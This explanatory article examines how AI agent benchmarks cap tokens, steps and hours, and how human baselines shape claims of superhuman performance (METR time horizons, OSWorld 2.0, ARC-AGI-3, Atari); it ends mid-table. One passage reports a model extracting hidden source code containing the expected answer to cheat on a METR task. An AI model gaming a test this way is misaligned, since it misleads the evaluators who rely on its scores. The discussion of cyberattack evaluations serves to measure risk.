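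This result doesn't show whether the model would also beat the teams over a month, because the teams were scored at only one time limit. Of the three, only PaperBench scored people at several times, and it stopped at 48 hours. Knowing how the two sides compare at another limit requires measuring both of them there.

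## How do evaluators limit time, tokens and steps in agent tests?

An agent can keep trying for as long as someone pays for it, so evaluators cap its hours, tokens, spending or *steps*. A step is one round in which the agent sees the result of its last action and chooses the next one. OpenAI let o1 work for 36 hours in PaperBench, but most agent tests stop much sooner, and many have no time limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the usual reasons for a limit, which are to keep the test affordable and its results comparable. Evaluators who set a limit also assume that a bigger budget would hardly change the score.

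The kind of limit tends to depend on the kind of work. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, the agent looks at screenshots, clicks and types until it finishes, an application crashes, or it reaches a fixed number of steps (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 much longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. Agents needed about 30 steps per task in the first version but often need more than 300 in the second, which allows up to 500.

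*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model. A limit in hours makes sense there because training a model takes hours on any hardware. AISI limits tokens in its simulated attack on a company network, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. MathArena, the project that ran the Project Euler attempts, limits how often a model can run code.

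| Test | Limit on one attempt | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | A fixed number of steps | About 2 minutes a task (median) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 500 steps | About 1.6 hours a task (median) |
| MLE-bench | 24 hours | Scores on Kaggle's leaderboards |
| AISI's network attack | 100 million tokens | 20 hours, by AISI's estimate |
| MathArena's Project Euler test | 200 runs of code | The five fastest solvers |

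### One run, four measures

Two agents from OSWorld 2.0 show how much depends on the unit. Both worked under the 500-step limit at their highest reasoning settings.

| Average per task | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 103 | 95 | 1.1 |
| Actions (tool calls) | 482 | 150 | 3.2 |
| Tokens written | 224,000 | 37,100 | 6.0 |
| Cost | $72.40 | $25.50 | 2.8 |
| Tasks completed | 20.6% | 13.0% | 1.6 |

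The two agents took almost the same number of steps, but Claude wrote six times as much text. How much work a step limit allows depends on how much an agent can fit into one step. Both agents could send several actions in one step, such as clicking on a field, typing a number and pressing Enter. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to send its actions one at a time, it took 318 steps per task and completed 13.9% of the tasks. When it could batch them, it took 597 actions in 161 steps per task and completed 18.2%.

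Under a step limit, the agent's thinking time also doesn't matter unless the screen changes in the meantime, as it does in six of the 108 tasks. For instance, a pop-up on a booking site moves away while the model is deciding where to click.

A token limit is harder on a model that writes at length, whether or not the extra text helps. Some evaluators count only the tokens the model writes, while others also count everything it reads. The second count grows much faster because an agent usually rereads its earlier work at every step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many tokens the step limits on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, allow in practice. A limit of 50 steps came to about 473,000 tokens, and a limit of 250 steps came to about 16 million, roughly 34 times as many.

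Holmes and Schmitt preferred tokens to hours when they analysed the Project Euler results, because elapsed time depends on the provider. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, has a median time limit of 15 minutes per task. Generating text continuously for 15 minutes, gpt-oss-120B would produce about 218,000 tokens at the slowest speed KDnuggets lists for it and 2.8 million at the fastest. But agents also spend part of the 15 minutes running programs, which faster text generation doesn't speed up.

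The number of tokens a dollar limit buys changes with prices. SWE-Bench Pro allowed $2 per attempt. At the prices Willison compared, $10 buys about 267,000 output tokens from Anthropic's model at normal speed but only 44,000 in fast mode. A dollar limit would therefore make the same model look worse in fast mode.

Costs are still worth reporting. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on OSWorld 2.0 but by this measure cost about $350 per completed task, compared with $196 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7 with batched actions.

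### Raising only the limit

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with far larger token budgets than usual. They recorded when each run first reached its best answer, so they could work out the score at any smaller budget by cutting off the same runs earlier. The scores below are averages over the six models, and the "before" figures are the final scores minus the reported gains.

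| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 50.8% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 29.8% | 41.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 67.0% | 67.3% |

The first two gains are large, but they don't come only from longer thinking. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The evaluation included only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the gains on them varied widely between models.

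The other two results are more reassuring for evaluators, because scores were nearly as high under the usual limits as under higher ones. The score on a fifth test, of medical advice, rose by only 0.3 points when the budget increased from 16,000 tokens to 10 million.

In the original *MLE-bench* study, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per Kaggle contest instead of 24, and the share of contests in which it earned a medal rose modestly, from 8.7% to 11.8%. Better systems have since improved far more without extra time. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* leaderboard lists a system at 77.8% in February 2026, within 24 hours, compared with 16.9% for the best system in the original study. The new system combines four models, and a limit on hours doesn't restrict how many models work at once.

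The security tests show the clearest need for large budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI writes that a model at 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

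To decide how much to spend on each attempt, AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. Suppose ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, ten at $5 produce four, and ten at $20 produce five. The cost per success is $20, $12.50 and $40 respectively, so the evaluator would choose the $5 limit.

That rule makes sense for someone buying finished work, but less sense for someone checking whether a model is dangerous, because in this example it would miss the fifth success. Raising the limit from $5 to $20 adds $150 to the total cost for that one success, and a determined attacker might pay it. AISI's own runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

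### Out of budget, or no longer improving?

A failed run may mean that the agent needed more time, or that more time would not have helped. The score alone can't distinguish the two, but the slope of the score near the limit gives a good indication. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2).

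The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 62% with 10 million has a result of 2 / log₁₀(2), or 6.6 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat the curve as flat if the result is below 1 point.

The small gains in the table look different when measured per tenfold increase in budget. The budget for Terminal-Bench increased by only about a third, so a gain of 1.3 points is equivalent to roughly 9 points per tenfold increase. SWE-Bench Pro's budget nearly doubled for a gain of 0.3 points, or about 1 point per tenfold increase. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached the limit, so a much larger budget might have raised their scores considerably.

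It also helps to record how each run ended. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run early if another model judged that the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Among runs without feedback, 35% of those on Terminal-Bench and 6% of those on FrontierMath used up their tokens. The rest were stopped for repetition. The repetition rule is also a limit, because an agent stopped for repeating an answer might have found a better one later.

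On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. It took only 95 steps on average, so most of its runs probably ended before the lowest limit. The agents in that study often dropped a requirement, missed a message that arrived partway through, or submitted without checking the result. A higher limit doesn't help an agent that stops early because it wrongly treats the task as finished.

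A flat curve can also mean that the test has become too easy. On AISI's network attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a later version of Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off by 100 million tokens. Sonnet was stuck at an early stage, while Mythos Preview completed most of the attack. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the same limit and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the later version finished it in 6 of 10. On narrower security tasks, AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100% on the longest tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens.

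A model that has levelled off at a low score may still succeed if it starts again. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, using ten short runs raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the share rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did slightly worse. The ten-run scores are achievable in practice only if someone can recognise the right answer among the ten.

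### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, an argument broke out over whether Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had mistaken an output limit for a limit on reasoning in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move.

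Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy versions. Reasoning models did better on versions of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones. Near the difficulty at which their scores fell to zero, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at a philanthropic foundation, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. He objected that long solutions didn't fit within the output limit, and that models sometimes stopped early and wrote that the list was getting too long. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models could write it. He also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of characters cross a river in a small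 boat, had no solution, but the researchers had still marked models as failing them.

The objection about length is easy to check. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Assuming about 10 tokens per move and a limit of 64,000 tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

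So no model could have listed the solution for 13 disks or more, and those failures aren't evidence about reasoning. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scored zero with ten disks, where the list takes up less than a sixth of the token limit. Critics of Lawsen's reply pointed this out, and Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. On the river puzzle, models did very well once the researchers left out the impossible versions, even with more than 100 pairs.

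The output limit explains the failures on the tallest towers but not those on shorter ones. Even those failures on shorter towers don't necessarily show that a model can't reason. A player who gets 99.9% of moves right would solve a ten-disk tower, which takes 1,023 moves, only 36% of the time. Many people would also make a mistake in a list that long, especially if they couldn't write anything down or see the pegs.

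### How long should an Atari game last?

Researchers training programs to play Atari games had met the same problem years earlier, and the time limit helped decide whether a program counted as superhuman. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that some studies stopped each game after 5 minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as *Atlantis*, a good program never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. Several programs had almost identical scores in such games only because they had all survived until time ran out.

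Studies usually measured programs against one set of human scores, with

normalised score = (program − random play) / (person − random play).

Random play scores 0% and the human baseline scores 100%. Rainbow, one of the best programs of the time, had a median score of about 200%, so it beat the baseline in more than half of the games. But the baseline players were far from the best, as the median world record was about 44 times the baseline on the same scale. Measured against the world records, the median score in Rainbow's original results fell to 4.2%, and Rainbow was superhuman in 2 of 58 games.

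Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow and an improved version, Rainbow-IQN, under stricter rules and scored them with three time limits. They counted a game as superhuman if the program beat the world record.

| Time limit | Rainbow: superhuman games | Median score | Rainbow-IQN: superhuman games | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% |
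| No limit | 3 | 2.83% | 4 | 3.13% |

The time limit affected whether a few games counted as superhuman, but it barely changed the median. Replacing the usual human scores with world records had a much larger effect, reducing the games in which Rainbow counted as superhuman from more than half to a handful.

Toromanoff and colleagues recommend no time limit, since people took several hours to set many of the records. In practice, they stopped games after 100 hours, or after 5 minutes without any points, because a software fault could leave a game running forever. Their reason for recommending no limit is fair, but unlimited games also reward endurance. Rainbow-IQN learned to play *Asteroids* indefinitely, while a human record holder eventually has to sleep. A score alone doesn't show whether an agent beat the record by playing for longer or by playing better in the same number of hours.

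Later researchers adopted the stricter comparison with human world records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) recommends it as the test of a truly superhuman program, and *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts the games in which a program equals or beats the world record.

### What people get in the comparison

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined claims that models had surpassed people at natural language understanding (NLU). They concluded that serious flaws in popular tests such as SuperGLUE undermined the comparison. Human scores often came from a small sample of the questions, while models answered all of them. The people were often online workers whose pay varied or went unreported, and who may have had little reason to try hard. Tedeschi and colleagues want researchers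 to give people and models the same questions, pay people fairly and describe who they were.

Paying workers per question can act as a hidden time limit, even when there is no deadline. A worker who gets 10 cents a question earns $12 an hour by answering one every 30 seconds, but only $3 an hour by spending two minutes on each. A model that beats such workers may only be beating people who rushed because of how they were paid.

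Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and recommended ways to make them more rigorous, including a reporting checklist. They ask evaluators to control how much effort people put in, give people and models comparable instructions and tools, and report details such as time limits, pay and whether participants could use AI. These are good recommendations, but effort is hard to compare when a model can make a thousand attempts in the time a person needs for one.

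METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks at several time limits. The 61 experts made 71 attempts under conditions equivalent to the agents'. The agents did better with a two-hour budget, and the experts did better with eight hours. METR also reported how both scores changed when it counted the best of several attempts, so readers can choose the comparison that matches their question.

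Few reports on AI models describe these limits in enough detail. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for the five main tests in their study. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit, and 93% gave no step limit. Some of the evaluations may not have had such a limit, but readers can't tell. McFadyen and colleagues compare a test with a single small budget to "evaluating a human expert under severe time pressure".

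The human baseline for AISI's network attack is even less certain, because the 20 hours people would need was estimated by AISI rather than measured in a timed trial, and the estimate doesn't include a success rate. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which is strong evidence that it can carry out such an attack. To call it superhuman at the task, an evaluator would need to know how often a stated group of experts succeeds and how many hours they had.

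## What does a task length in human hours say about speed?

METR measures the ability of AI agents in human time. It times people on most of its tasks, which AISI did not do for its network attack. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the agent will complete at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which means it predicts that GPT-5 will complete about half of the tasks that take people that long. The figure doesn't measure how long GPT-5 can work unaided or how long it takes to finish a task.

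### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes 8 hours. The version METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks.

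METR arrives at a horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in all, with mostly the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.
2. METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2.
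3. The agent makes six separate attempts at the task, each with a limit on tokens and time. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve passes through 50% or 80%.

The curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))),

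where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the human time doubles. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so β × log₂(137 / 25) = ln 4, which gives β = 0.565. The curve predicts that GPT-5 will complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

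These are averages over many tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. On the rest, the outcome varied from run to run.

### What happened to the agent's time

The formula for the horizon doesn't include how long the agent works. METR calls the horizon a measure of difficulty and says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agents take fewer actions, often write a program in one go, and look up less information. METR doesn't report exact times because they vary greatly with the provider and the agent's set-up.

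The one-second system and the one-day system would therefore have the same horizon, unless the slower one exceeded METR's time limit. Moving a model to faster chips would likewise leave its horizon unchanged. "Several times faster" describes only the successful runs, so it doesn't indicate how long an agent may spend on a task before failing.

The human hours must be serial, however. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one fault reveals the next. A long horizon is therefore evidence that an agent can carry out a long series of dependent steps, but not of how quickly it finishes them.

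METR also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Van der Linden's model of test-takers has separate numbers for how difficult a question is and how time-consuming it is, and METR in effect uses time in place of difficulty. This works fairly well overall. In the original study, human time (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

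Human task length tracks difficulty for AI less well in some ranges than in others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and estimated each task's difficulty from the systems' results. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

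How difficult an hour of human work is for a machine depends even more on the kind of work. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original study, published a list of its limitations through METR. He notes that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

### Whose hours?

If METR doubled the human time for every task, every horizon would double too, although the agents had done nothing differently. Any choice that makes people look slower therefore makes the agents look more capable. METR's choices push in both directions:

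| METR's choice | Alternative | Effect of METR's choice on horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people to be quick | Letting them work at their usual pace | Shorter |
| Leaving out failed attempts | Counting them as unfinished work | Shorter |
| Taking the geometric mean | Taking the ordinary average | About a fifth shorter |
| Hiring people new to the code | Timing people who maintain it | Longer, perhaps by 5 to 18 times |
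| Hiring skilled professionals | Hiring top engineers | Longer |
| Using expert values for some tasks | Timing people on every task | Unclear |

In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. METR calculated task lengths from the successful attempts only, so it left out nearly half of them. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successful times and rates the task at 2.8 hours. *Survival analysis*, a set of statistical methods for durations that were cut short, would treat the third attempt as evidence that the task takes that person more than 8 hours. Even if that person had been about to finish, the geometric mean of all three times would be 4 hours.

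Kwa accepts that including the failures this way would increase the estimated task lengths. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. That is a sensible reason not to treat the failures as timings, but the remaining times come only from people who succeeded, who were probably faster than average.

Lack of context has the opposite effect, which may be much larger. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times.

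Contractors are a fairer comparison than experienced employees if the aim is to measure what an agent can do with an unfamiliar problem, because agents also start without context. But for a company that would otherwise give the job to an experienced employee, a horizon based on contractors' times overstates the agent's ability.

Most of these choices matter less for the rate of progress than for any one model's horizon, since multiplying every human time by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. But most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR relies on estimates for them. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a usable set of timings.

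### Where the human and AI curves cross

A 50% success rate can be better than it sounds, because people fail at METR's tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on an online forum, therefore proposes comparing agents with people at each task length. According to a curve fitted to METR's data on its human participants, their success rate falls to 50% at 98 minutes. GPT-5's falls to 50% at 137 minutes, so by this measure it was already ahead of them.

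People's success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, though. The slope of their curve is 0.38, compared with 0.565 for GPT-5, so at some length the two curves cross. Let A stand for the AI system and H for the people. Their chances are equal when

β_A × (log₂ h_A − log₂ t) = β_H × (log₂ h_H − log₂ t),

and solving for t gives

log₂ t = (β_A × log₂ h_A − β_H × log₂ h_H) / (β_A − β_H).

For GPT-5 this is

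(0.565 × 7.098 − 0.38 × 6.615) / (0.565 − 0.38) = 8.09,

and 2^8.09 is about 272 minutes, or 4.5 hours. The post reports the same figure. The two curves predict these success rates:

| Length of task (human time) | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% |

On this evidence, GPT-5 was superhuman in the sense that it was more reliable than METR's participants on tasks shorter than 4.5 hours. The task length at which the AI and human success curves cross is a better basis for such a claim than the 50% horizon, because it includes a human baseline. A fixed threshold can also be higher than the success rate people achieve. The participants' predicted success rate on month-long tasks is only about 3%, so a system could match them at that length and still fall far short of 50%.

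The crossing also grows much faster than the 50% horizon. By the post's estimate, the crossing doubled every 1.9 months on models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure. Most of this difference comes from the formula, which makes the crossing more sensitive to the same progress. If GPT-5's 50% horizon doubled and its slope stayed the same, log₂ t would rise by 0.565 / 0.185, or about 3, so the crossing would double about three times. With the horizon doubling every 6.8 months, the crossing would therefore double about every 2.3 months.

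That sensitivity becomes extreme when the slopes are nearly equal. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, which differed from the human slope by 0.02. Its estimated crossing was at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking this number literally.

### How hard did the people try?

METR has played down its human success rates because the participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. Someone who gives up on an eight-hour task after three hours may be bored rather than incapable. With better incentives, human success rates would probably fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

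The post tests how much this could matter by assuming that people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, and keeping the human curve's intercept the same. The same formula gives the GPT-5 figure in the last column.

| Model | Crossing with METR's participants | Crossing with more reliable people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 7.3 hours | 39 minutes |
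| Claude Opus 4.5 | 444 billion minutes | 36 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 beats METR's participants at any practical task length, but if people are assumed to be more reliable, it beats them only on tasks under 36 minutes. The post argues that imperfect human data are still better than a threshold based on no human data. It also projects that models would overtake the more reliable people at every length in December 2026, only about four months after overtaking METR's participants in September. But that projection depends on fitting a curve that rises to infinity, and the post concedes that the statistical case for this curve depends on which models are included.

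Nguyen and Fithian found that, on 11 of 12 measures, giving all AI systems the same slope predicted unseen results better than METR's separate slopes did. Much of the apparent difference between the slopes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (0.58) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.40) may therefore be noise, and the 800,000-year crossing depends on that difference.

One commenter on the post asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% chance of success at a year-long task, and whether those who failed would still fail given ten years. METR's human success rates can't answer this because they combine people who could not do a task with people who stopped before finishing. Timed tests of machines also fail to separate inability from slowness. To find the crossing reliably, researchers would have to pay people well enough to persist and record how their success rate changed with the time allowed.

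### Horizons of a day and longer

METR's estimates become less certain as agents approach the longest tasks in its suite. Kwa gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He writes that he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Changing the tasks can also change an estimate. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes.

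In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) accordingly leaves out models above 16 hours when it projects the trend. Fitting a curve can still produce a number for such a model, but the model fails too few long tasks to show where its success rate drops to 50%.

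METR next had difficulty deciding which runs to count as successes. In June it began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs with cheating.

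METR published a longer set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

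A working week is well beyond the old 16-hour ceiling, but the human times may be less reliable at that length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as *estimated* to take people far longer than the old ones. If METR's estimates were twice the true times, a reported one-week horizon would be half a week.

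The update also includes work that a program can't easily score, and the models did worse on it. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A horizon based on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence of how well a model would do this kind of work, however many hours a person would need for it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues more broadly, from data released by OpenAI and Google, that AI systems' horizons on the companies' real research tasks are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, because real work is messier than a benchmark. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. The newer paper argues that the gap is growing. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew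 much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, but they are a good reason not to assume that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks means an agent can take over a week of an employee's work.

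## Can counting actions replace the clock?

METR's time horizon does not count how long an agent works, but it still depends on how long tasks take people. ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize released in March 2026, does not use time to score either people or AI systems. It presents unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and measures *action efficiency*, which is how few interactions a player needs to solve a game, compared with people.

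Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, players can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They have to work out what these controls do and how to win. Unlike the live tasks in Realtime-Bench, the game does not change while the player thinks. The one-second system and the one-day system would therefore get the same score if they made the same moves.

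### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts every command that affects the game as an action. Reasoning and tool calls are free. Restarting a level costs an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes. For each level that a system completes,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are:

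| Actions taken | Level score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 115% (capped) |
| 9 | 115% (capped) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 1% |

The last row is only an illustration. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, official runs stop at five times the human number of actions, which is 50 in this case.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. A system that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%. No game score can exceed 100%, and the total score is the average over all games.

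Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes wasted actions. A system that completes all five levels but takes three times as many actions as the baseline on each scores 11%, while one that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. Most people would probably say the first system had understood more of the game.

### From the second-best player to the median

ARC Prize tested about ten first-time players on most games. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions those players had needed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that people and machines were scored on different scales. When ARC Prize said people could solve 100% of the games, it meant that at least two people had completed each one. The models' scores, all below 1%, came from comparing their action counts with the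 second-best player's and squaring the result.

In April 2026, ARC Prize changed its human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the reason. On at least one level, a player could make an early choice that ruled out the shortest solution, with no way of knowing this at the time. With a very strict baseline, that one choice could dominate the score.

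The foundation also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Some players had easily beaten the baseline on every level but one and still scored below 100%. With the higher cap, good levels can make up for a bad one. In a five-level game, a system that comfortably beats the baseline on four levels and needs twice as many actions on the last now scores 85% instead of 75%.

The choice of baseline can greatly change a system's score. Suppose ten people finish a level in 20, 24, 27, 30, 34, 40, 45, 52, 60 and 75 actions. With an even number of players, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values, here 40. An AI system that needs 40 actions scores 100% against that baseline, but only 36% against the second-best player's 24. ARC Prize puts the actual effect of both changes at about half a percentage point. That was more than the best model's score at launch, 0.37%, but a system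 that completes most levels could gain much more.

On the hardest levels, the new baseline is often the same as the old one. If only two or three people finish a level, the median player under this rule is also the second-best. This happened on the final level, which has the most weight, in five of the 25 public games.

### Who the people were

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while its later account gives 458 participants. The participants were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. The foundation paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. It asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

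People played against a clock, even though the score doesn't include time. They were also paid for solving games, not for using fewer actions. A participant who tried something out instead of thinking for another minute could earn the next $5 sooner, which may have raised the human action counts. However, some participants cared enough about efficiency to restart levels and look for a shorter solution.

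Results varied widely between players and games. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. Across the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A typical first-time player would therefore score well below 100%. A critic on an online forum, momom2, made a rough guess from the published graphs, with Claude's help, that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

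The median also excludes players who failed the level, just as METR's task lengths exclude failed attempts. Beating the baseline therefore means using fewer actions than the median successful player, which is harder than beating the median participant.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September 2026 results on 55 games that the foundation keeps private. The foundation ran the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

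| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
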